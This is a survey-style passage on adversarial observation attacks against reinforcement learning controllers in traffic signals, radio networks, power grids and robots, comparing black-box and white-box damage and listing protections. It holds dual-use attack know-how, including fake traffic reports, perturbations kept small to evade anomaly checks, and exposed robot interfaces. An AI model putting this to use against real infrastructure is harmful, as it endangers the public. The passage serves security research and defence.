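In a simulator, a researcher can perturb the observation just before the policy receives it. An attacker of a deployed agent must first gain control of a link, a program or a sensor, which usually gives them other kinds of access too. Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that anyone who can change an agent's observations can probably also read them. An attacker who can read the observations lacks only the agent's actions to have the data needed to train an imitator.

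### Routes to the input

In the remote-server example of Inkawhich and colleagues, the server returns actions to the vehicle on a separate channel from the camera images, and the rewards may come from somewhere else. An attacker on the camera link may not see the actions or rewards if those channels are private or encrypted. The attacker can't reset the vehicle, and can query the policy only by altering a frame that the vehicle then acts on. That allows one query per decision, but even adaptive sampling needs more than a thousand queries per frame. Snooping attacks suit this kind of access best. A universal perturbation computed on an imitator would also avoid having to rewrite frames that the server has already stored.

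Xiao and colleagues mention malicious code in the software that processes a robot's camera images. An attacker with such code can change the observation after the camera captures it, as Fan and colleagues did in their robot trial, and may see the actions too. But if the policy runs on the same computer, the attacker may be able to copy its weights and use a white-box attack. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that even low-level access to the controller's host, or to a backup server, could be enough to do this. A black-box attack therefore makes sense here mainly if the policy runs on separate or locked hardware. An attacker who can buy the same model of robot could then query and reset it freely, which would make SEBA's 800,000 training queries feasible.

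Controllers of mobile networks, power grids and traffic lights act on measurements from many devices. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), which connects phones to a mobile network using parts from several suppliers, apps from outside companies read shared measurements and adjust the network. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) lists shared data layers, other apps and management services among the places that measurements can pass through before they influence a decision. An attacker who controls one of these may be able to read a lot of data but change only some of it. The attacker can't reset the network, and any query affects live service. Imitating the agent from logged measurements and decisions therefore suits this attacker best.

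An outsider has much less access. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) points out that the base station keeps its agent's state internally, where a wireless attacker can't read or change it. The attacker in that study trains a surrogate and uses it to decide when to jam transmissions. This is not an observation attack, because jamming changes what actually happens in the network.

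### False reports at a traffic light

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) defines its attacker's access with unusual precision. The victim is a PPO agent that controls the traffic signals in a simulation of a real intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds, it chooses one of eight signal phases based on the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes. Radio reports from vehicles supply these 16 numbers.

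The attacker controls the reports from one of the four roads into the intersection. It sees the four numbers for that road and the signal phases, and can only add phantom vehicles to the road's two queues. An imitator trained on this partial view predicted the victim's phase correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for an imitator that saw all the reports. The table shows the average waiting time in seconds when the attacker can add up to 10 or 20 vehicles per lane.

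| Attack | 10 vehicles | 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random number of extra vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Imitator that sees one road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Imitator that sees all roads | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |

Always reporting the maximum, which requires no knowledge of the controller, did at least as much damage as either imitator. The attacker can only increase two numbers, so there is almost nothing to compute. On an Atari screen, the attacker has to choose a direction for each of 28,224 inputs, so a gradient is far more useful. If the random attack adds half the maximum on average, its smaller additions roughly account for its weaker effect. With a limit of 20 vehicles, it caused about the same delay as always adding 10.

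Access to the victim's weights also made little difference. In a separate comparison with 10 vehicles per lane, an attack using the victim's gradients raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the imitator. When the white-box attacker could raise or lower all 16 numbers, the wait rose to 56.4 seconds. In this system, the number of inputs the attacker can change matters much more than knowledge of the policy.

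Almost all of the delay affected other drivers. With the one-road imitator and 10 phantom vehicles per lane, the average wait dropped from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's road but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other roads. Waits at the intersection were still shorter under every attack in the table than under a fixed-time controller, where they averaged 38.9 seconds.

The controller in the table may also have been unusually easy to attack. The paper gives an average wait of 11.9 seconds across five separately trained controllers under the 10-vehicle attack, but its limitations section says all the results come from a single controller.

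### Radio networks and power grids

Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, attacked two O-RAN apps using a malicious app that can read and write shared measurements. The victims were classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents, but the attack used the familiar method of computing a universal perturbation on a clone that imitates the victim's chosen labels.

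A pattern prepared in advance on a clone with a different architecture reduced the accuracy of an app that detects radio interference to 37% at a perturbation budget of 0.5. A pattern from a clone with the app's own architecture worked about as well. At a budget of 0.1, the first clone's pattern left accuracy at 99%, so the attack needed large changes to succeed. Computing a new FGSM perturbation for each input took about four seconds on the first clone, and 87.5% of inputs went through unaltered. A prepared pattern is much more practical because the app has to decide within a second.

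The second victim saves power by switching off cells when demand is low. In an emulated network, the attack made it switch off two of six cells at a busy time, and data speeds dropped sharply.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on reinforcement learning agents in simulated power grids. The attacker estimates gradients by finite differences, then falsifies the figures for electricity demand and renewable generation by up to 5%. In a voltage control task, this pushed the grid more than three times as far outside its safe range as with a conventional controller.

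They consider query access realistic, but a live grid controller acts on every input it receives, so the attacker would need a copy of the controller or an interface that returns its decisions without carrying them out. With either, the attacker needs only a modest number of queries, because a grid agent has far fewer inputs than one that takes images.

### A robot with exposed sensors

*CVE-2025-41110* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. The robot's internal messaging did not require authentication by default, so an attacker could view all its data. The attacker could also take full control of the robot.

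Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) lists another flaw in the same robot, published in July 2026. It let an attacker on the robot's internal network view live camera feeds, manage sensors such as GPS and lidar, and control the robot's movements. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* reported no fix at the time.

An attacker with this access could drive or stop the robot directly, so they would gain little from perturbing its observations. Other robots may be better protected. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, finds large differences between manufacturers and describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted security benchmark.

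### Whether small perturbations matter

Even an attacker who can't send commands could blank the sensors, replay old data or report wildly false readings, so carefully computed small perturbations may be unnecessary. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this case for image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Researchers had often used the altered sign to motivate their work. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system in which an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

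The traffic results support this objection, since the crudest false data worked as well as the computed kind. A real attacker could add more than 10 or 20 phantom vehicles per lane unless a plausibility check prevented it.

An attacker might falsify observations because access to a sensor doesn't always include access to commands. A driver can report a false queue to a traffic light but can't set the signal, and an O-RAN app may be allowed to write measurements but not to control cells. On the Vision 60, though, access to the sensor did include access to commands. The same seems likely in *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024), where the attacker has compromised the app that assigns phones to cells and could presumably change its decisions directly. Limited access also doesn't explain why the changes to observations would have to be small.

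A better reason to keep perturbations small is to evade anomaly checks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Blanking a camera may also trigger a safe stop, because designers have to plan for sensor failure anyway. *SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid robot security, describes an experiment in which small, gradual errors in motion-sensor readings made a four-legged robot fall in 87% of trials despite a fallback controller. A comparison with larger or more sudden errors would show whether it mattered that these were small and gradual.

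Replayed data can look plausible too, because it was once real. Broda-Milian and colleagues give three reasons why an attacker might still prefer computed perturbations:

- The attacker may be unable to change some inputs, such as the controller's clock, and old readings would then not match the time.
- The recordings may not contain a situation in which the agent takes the action the attacker wants.
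- Switching to old data can cause larger jumps between readings.

The advantage was limited in their building controller. A white-box attack that changed most readings by at most 0.03 passed a statistical test that compared its observations with clean ones, but the same test detected the attack when the researchers compared the changes from one reading to the next. A real defender would find detection harder, because the test used the clean versions of the attacked observations. The attack raised electricity use by 8.5 to 10.4 percentage points for agents with continuous actions, but by only 2.5 for an agent with discrete actions. The black-box snooping attack could cancel the controller's savings only with perturbations large enough to detect. In this system, evading detection is therefore a good reason to study small white-box perturbations but a weak reason to study black-box attacks.

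In the power-grid study, Chen, Arnold and colleagues assume that small changes will pass the grid's check for bad data. That depends on the check, so a 5% budget alone is not enough to show that the changes would go undetected.

Small perturbations can also serve as a worst-case test even if nobody attacks the agent. Chen, Arnold and colleagues suggest treating the attacker as the worst possible measurement error. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) uses perturbation agents to test a controller for a simulated grid and to map which measurements are most vulnerable. An operator could use this map to decide which sensors to protect first.

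The worst case is more realistic for agents with fewer inputs. In the linear Pong example, its 168-fold advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs, so for a traffic controller with 16 inputs the advantage would be only fourfold. If each of those 16 inputs had an error of fixed size and random sign at every decision, the worst combination of signs would occur about once in 65,536 decisions, or about once a week for a controller that decides every ten seconds. An Atari agent has so many inputs that its worst case would effectively never occur by chance.

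This reply holds for all the controllers described here, but it mainly justifies white-box attacks, because an operator testing its own agent has the weights. The operator needs black-box attacks mostly to check for masked gradients.

### Protections that remove access

Ordinary security measures can block each kind of access, often without any change to the policy.

| Protection | Access it removes | Attacks it hinders |
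|---|---|---|
| Authenticated sensor messages | altering data on the link | all attacks through the link |
| Encrypted observations and actions | reading data on the link | snooping, imitation |
| Read-only permissions for apps | altering shared measurements | all attacks by other apps |
| Rate limits on test inputs | queries | gradient estimation, random search, SEBA |
| Restricted release of logs | recordings | imitation, demonstration attacks |

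Authentication shows who sent a message but doesn't verify its contents, so Saleh and colleagues point out that an attacker with compromised credentials can still send false traffic reports. They suggest checking whether reports from different roads are consistent and whether a queue could physically have grown so fast. Messages also need protection against replay. *SoK* describes a weakness in a security standard for robot messaging that lets an attacker inject old messages even when encryption is on.

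Under O-RAN specifications, apps must authenticate themselves and can access only what their role allows. Gajjar and colleagues warn that these controls fail if an operator gives an app permission to write measurements when it only needs to read them. Malicious code can also pass the initial checks and become active later, and most O-RAN controllers don't monitor how apps behave once they are running.

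Rate limits work best when the attacker can reach the policy only through the operator's system. Gilmer and colleagues note that a website might ban an attacker after a single prohibited upload, which would rule out any attack that needs hundreds of queries. But a limit on one robot does not protect it from an attacker who experiments on another robot running the same policy.

An operator may not control all the logs either. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the Unitree G1 humanoid robot sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Whether this data would help an attacker depends on how much each transmission contains. A single snapshot per transmission would not show how the robot responds from one moment to the next, which both an imitator and a dynamics model have to learn.

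## How much damage is lost without the weights

Keeping an agent's weights secret protects it only if attackers do less damage without them. The share of white-box damage measures how much less, by comparing two attacks on the same victim at the same perturbation budget:

share = (R₀ − R_b) / (R₀ − R_w)

Here R₀ is the victim's average return without an attack, R_b is its return under the black-box attack, and R_w is its return under the white-box attack. For a safety cost, which attacks raise, both differences change sign. A share of 0 means the black-box attack did no harm, and a share of 1 means it did as much harm as the white-box attack.

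The table applies this formula to published averages. The SEBA rows use results from Huang, Jin and colleagues, and the Breakout rows use results from *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. The MountainCar rows use results from Russo and Proutiere's *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019). For Pong, the FGSM row for A3C comes from Yu and Sun, and the FGSM row for DQN comes from Xiao and colleagues. The robot rows use results from Fan and colleagues and give costs, so higher numbers there mean more damage.

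| Victim | Black-box attack | White-box attack | No attack | Black-box | White-box | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, Rainbow | SEBA | PA-AD | 21 | 3 | −21 | 0.43 |
| Freeway, Rainbow | SEBA | PA-AD | 34 | 10 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Alien, Rainbow | SEBA | PA-AD | 8,858 | 982 | 443 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah Run | SEBA | PGD | 859 | 1.6 | 151 | 1.21 |
| Cheetah Run | SEBA | MAD | 859 | 1.6 | 29 | 1.03 |
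| Hopper Stand | SEBA | PGD | 850 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Breakout, DQN | FGSM | FGSM | 356 | 118 | 34 | 0.74 |
| Breakout, DQN | AAT | AAT | 356 | 28 | 6.6 | 0.94 |
| Pong, A3C | FGSM | FGSM | 20.6 | 19.5 | −21.0 | 0.03 |
| Pong, DQN | FGSM | FGSM | 6 | −14 | −14 | 1.00 |
| MountainCar | learned | one-step gradient | −103 | −163 | −135 | 1.92 |
| MountainCar | learned | learned, with the policy | −103 | −163 | −174 | 0.85 |
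| Driving robot | MAD | MAD | 9.0% | 34.7% | 83.9% | 0.34 |
| Driving robot | demonstration | demonstration | 9.0% | 65.2% | 81.9% | 0.77 |

### When the share misleads

On Hopper Stand, PGD, SEBA and even SimBA all left the robot with less than 1% of its normal reward. Any attack that strong has a share near 1, because there is almost no reward left to lose. The result shows that this agent is easy to defeat, but it doesn't show whether having the weights would help against an agent that is harder to defeat.

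Even when the share is near 1, the victim's remaining score can differ greatly between the black-box and white-box versions of an attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* proposes AAT, which generates each perturbation from the history of the episode. Its share against the Breakout DQN is 0.94, yet the victim scores more than four times as much under the black-box version as under the white-box one. An operator who cares about any remaining performance therefore needs the returns as well as the share.

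The choice of white-box attack matters even more. On Pong, SEBA's share is 0.43 against PA-AD but 3.0 against MAD, which lowered the score only from 21 to 15. In the robot experiments, Fan and colleagues also tried a white-box attack that follows the victim's cost critic, and it raised the cost only to 22.5%. The demonstration attack's share would be 4.2 against that attack, instead of 0.77. They explain that the critic was nearly flat within the budget, so its gradient mostly made the robot slow down.

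A share above 1 means the white-box attack was not the best available. The two attacks often have different aims, as PGD and SEBA do, and the share then reflects both the value of having the weights and the value of planning ahead.

### The same attack with and without the weights

Most of this confusion goes away when the same attack is run under both kinds of access. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it loses a point at every step for up to 200 steps. Russo and Proutiere used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that saw only the car's state and the rewards. A second attacker could also use the victim's policy while exploring. It sometimes shifted its perturbation to make the victim's least preferred action more likely, most strongly in states where the victim had a clear preference.

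Without the weights, the learned attack did 85% as much damage as the version that used the policy, and nearly twice as much as a one-step gradient attack that had the weights. In this task, planning ahead increased the damage more than having the weights did. These figures are averages over 500 episodes, and the benefit of using the policy depended heavily on the settings. Both learned attacks also have the same optimum, so longer training might narrow the gap between them.

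The driving robot's failure rate is the percentage of 300 steps on which it broke a speed or turning limit, or which it never drove because it had left the track. Losing access to the weights lowered this rate by 49.2 percentage points for MAD (p = 0.005) but by only 16.8 points for the demonstration attack (p = 0.24), a difference that could be due to chance. The shares of 0.34 and 0.77 are rough because each attack had only five driving segments with the victim's gradients, and the researchers pooled sessions from two days without alternating the attacks. Random noise can't explain either share, however, since it left the failure rate at 8.0%.

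Fan and colleagues also ran the demonstration attack in simulation with both kinds of gradient. The next table shows the average safety cost per episode at ε = 0.10. In the "scrambled score" column, the attacker had the victim's gradients but used safety scores trained on shuffled labels, which can't distinguish the safe recordings from the attacker's own episodes.

| Task | No attack | Noise | Surrogate's gradients | Victim's gradients | Victim's gradients, scrambled score | Share | Share above noise |
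|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 | 52.8 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 49.8 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 14.9 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 | 83.9 | 0.25 | −0.46 |

On the first three tasks, the choice of objective mattered more than access to the weights. An attacker with the right objective and a surrogate did more damage than one with the victim's gradients and a meaningless objective. The surrogate figures are averages over 50 episodes and the others over 20, so small differences between them mean little.

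The last column measures the damage beyond what noise causes:

share above noise = (C_b − C_n) / (C_w − C_n)

where C_b, C_w and C_n are the costs under the black-box attack, the white-box attack and noise. On DroneRun it is negative, because noise did almost twice as much damage as the surrogate attack. The ordinary share of 0.25 would wrongly suggest that the attacker had kept a quarter of the advantage of having the weights.

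The same correction lowers the shares for the query attack that Li and colleagues ran on two robot-arm models. The ordinary shares are 0.75 and 0.71, and the shares above noise are 0.44 and 0.41.

### Algorithms that resist noise but not gradients

In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) tested whether some training algorithms resist attacks better than others. They trained agents with PPO, TRPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3 (a more stable version of DDPG) on five simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker and Hopper. Each result is an average over six seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

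Their black-box attacks use simple rules to add errors to the observations or the actions. An error can have the same sign as the true value, the opposite sign or a random sign, and its size can depend on that value or on the range of possible actions. The attacker learns nothing about the victim, so these attacks are closer to structured noise than to SEBA or snooping. The white-box attacks were FGSM and 25-step PGD on the observations, and a gradient attack on the actions.

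Opposite-sign errors generally did the most damage. On HalfCheetah, the observation attacks caused their largest drop in reward at budgets below 10%. Across the five robots, the effect of these attacks levelled off as the budget grew. Errors in the actions did increasing damage up to the largest budget of 200%.

TD3 and SAC resisted the simple attacks best, and DDPG resisted them worst. Liu, Lee and Sarkar suggest that TD3 and SAC benefit from features that resemble training under perturbation, such as the noise TD3 adds to actions when it computes its learning targets. But TD3 and DDPG were among the most sensitive algorithms under FGSM and PGD, and SAC lost a large part of its reward under even a small white-box attack on its actions. Testing only with noise would therefore have given the wrong ranking.

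The study's overall white-box ranking still puts TD3 first despite its sensitivity to FGSM and PGD, probably because the ranking also includes the attack on actions. At small budgets, that attack raised TD3's reward by almost 100%, with most of the increase coming from Ant.

The results can't show what share of white-box damage a black-box attack achieves. Liu, Lee and Sarkar point out that they set the black-box budgets as percentages but took the white-box budgets from earlier papers, and that they compared simple noise with optimised perturbations.

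Andam and colleagues made a more direct comparison on 22 tasks for teams of agents. At each budget, they compared their own attacks with a white-box attack, an imitation attack and the most damaging of several kinds of random noise. One of their attacks, Misalign, has access to observations but not actions, and it did almost as much damage as the white-box attack on two StarCraft tasks. It also did more damage than the imitation attack at many budgets on all but one StarCraft task, so having more information did not guarantee more damage.

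The paper plots returns without listing them, so the exact share of damage lost without the weights is unavailable. It argues that returns don't always reflect all of the harm. On one food-gathering task, Misalign made episodes almost four times as long at the largest attack budget, which would waste a real operator's time and energy even if the team eventually finished.

### What changes the share

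Poor models can make a black-box attack fail completely. For one pair of CarRun controllers, Fan and colleagues could not recover a useful safety score from each controller's own recordings, and the costs at ε = 0.10 were 4.9 and 0.0. When they swapped the recordings between the controllers, the costs rose to 102.4 and 129.8. The swap changed the score, the dynamics model and the surrogate together, so it doesn't show which of them had failed. The 2017 Atari experiment on ordinary transfer changed the surrogate more selectively. Using a different seed reduced the damage somewhat, and using a different algorithm reduced it more.

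A larger budget can raise the transferred attack's share of the white-box damage even when the surrogate is no better. In the linear Pong model, the transferred perturbation shifts the score by a fixed fraction of the white-box shift at every budget. Suppose this fraction is 20%, damage is proportional to the shift, and the white-box attack defeats the victim completely at ε = 0.01. The share is then 0.20 at that budget. At ε = 0.02 the transferred attack's damage doubles but the white-box attack's cannot increase, so the share rises to 0.40. It reaches 1 at ε = 0.05. The driving results of Xiao and colleagues fit this pattern, with the share rising from 0.93 to 0.98 when they doubled the budget.

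A more stable measure is how much extra budget the black-box attacker needs to do the same damage. In the example, it always needs five times as much, as long as neither attack has reached the floor. On DroneRun, the surrogate attack caused a cost of 256 at ε = 0.20, close to the 267 caused by the attack using the victim's gradients at half that budget. Both costs are near the maximum of 300, so "twice the budget" is only a rough estimate, but it describes the attacker's disadvantage better than a share of 0.25.

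**The norm.** In the 2017 Atari experiment, perturbations that changed a few pixels by a lot lost much less of their effect in transfer than those that changed every pixel slightly. That comparison used the same policies throughout, but comparing norms across papers is much harder. Russo and Proutiere brought a Pong agent close to the lowest possible score by moving the ball or a paddle by one pixel, which they equate to ε = 0.013. But a pixel at the edge of a moved object changes by the full contrast between object and background, which would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of that size.

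Planning ahead increases the damage but doesn't reliably increase the share. The Breakout experiment tested nine attacks on four victims, with and without the weights. FGSM had shares of 0.74 to 0.77, and PA-AD, which plans for long-run reward, had 0.79 to 0.91. EDGE doesn't plan; it selects important steps and perturbs them with the Carlini–Wagner method, and its shares were 0.96 to 0.97. AAT, which does plan, had similar shares of 0.94 to 0.97 but left the victims with returns of 20 to 28, compared with 57 to 61 under EDGE. The attacks also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of planning.

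Differences between papers are much weaker evidence than any of these comparisons. The shares for Pong in the table are 0.03, 0.43 and 1.00, but the three experiments used different victims, attacks and budgets, any of which could explain the spread. Changing the victim's algorithm alone made little difference to FGSM's share on Breakout, but that result covers only one game and one attack.

### A fair comparison

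A fair comparison uses the same victim, starting conditions, norm, budget and measure of damage for both attacks. It should report two shares, each the black-box attack's damage divided by a white-box attack's damage. The first compares an attack with the same attack given the weights, which isolates the value of access. The second compares the best black-box attack with the strongest known white-box attack, which measures how much protection an operator gets from keeping the weights secret. For the DQN on Breakout, transferred FGSM does 0.74 of the damage of FGSM with the weights and 0.68 of the damage of the strongest white-box attack in the experiment.

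The noise control should use as much of the budget as the attack. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a typical size of ε/√3, about 0.58ε, while FGSM changes every input by the full ε. Andam and colleagues therefore also tested noise that moves each input by exactly ε in a random direction. In another robot test at ε = 0.2, Fan and colleagues matched the noise to the attack in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size, and the robot still never left the track under the noise.

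Results should cover several separately trained victims and surrogates and include an interval for the share itself. When the white-box attack does little damage, a small error in measuring that damage can change the share a lot.

On the Atari games, PA-AD had the weights but also used far more training steps and queries than SEBA, so the share of 0.43 on Pong doesn't measure the value of the weights alone. OPTIMAL had the same training budget and long-run aim as PA-AD but no weights, and its shares were only 0.07 on Pong, 0.07 on Freeway and 0.17 on Alien. SEBA recovered much of that loss with less training.

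Some attacks also need training data. AAT produces a perturbation in about 2 milliseconds, but it first has to learn from thousands of recorded attacks. On Seaquest, AAT reduced a DQN's return by 85% after learning from successful FGSM attacks, but by only 2.5% after learning from random ones. An attacker without the weights has to produce the successful examples on a substitute. The demonstration attack needed much less data, only its 20 recordings plus 12,000 environment steps for each simulated victim.

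None of these studies meets all the conditions:

| Study | Same attack or aim with and without the weights | Random noise | Repeats | Attacker's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Jin and colleagues | same aim as PA-AD only | no | 10 seeds | environment steps and queries |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* | yes | no | 10 runs | computing time, amount of data |
| Fan and colleagues, robot | yes | yes | 5 to 19 segments for the attacks in the table of shares | no extra queries |
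| Russo and Proutiere, MountainCar | yes | no | 5 seeds, 500 episodes | not compared |
| Andam and colleagues | yes, for imitation | yes, several kinds | 50 episodes | recorded steps |
| Liu, Lee and Sarkar | no | used as the black-box attack | 6 seeds, 600 episodes | not compared |
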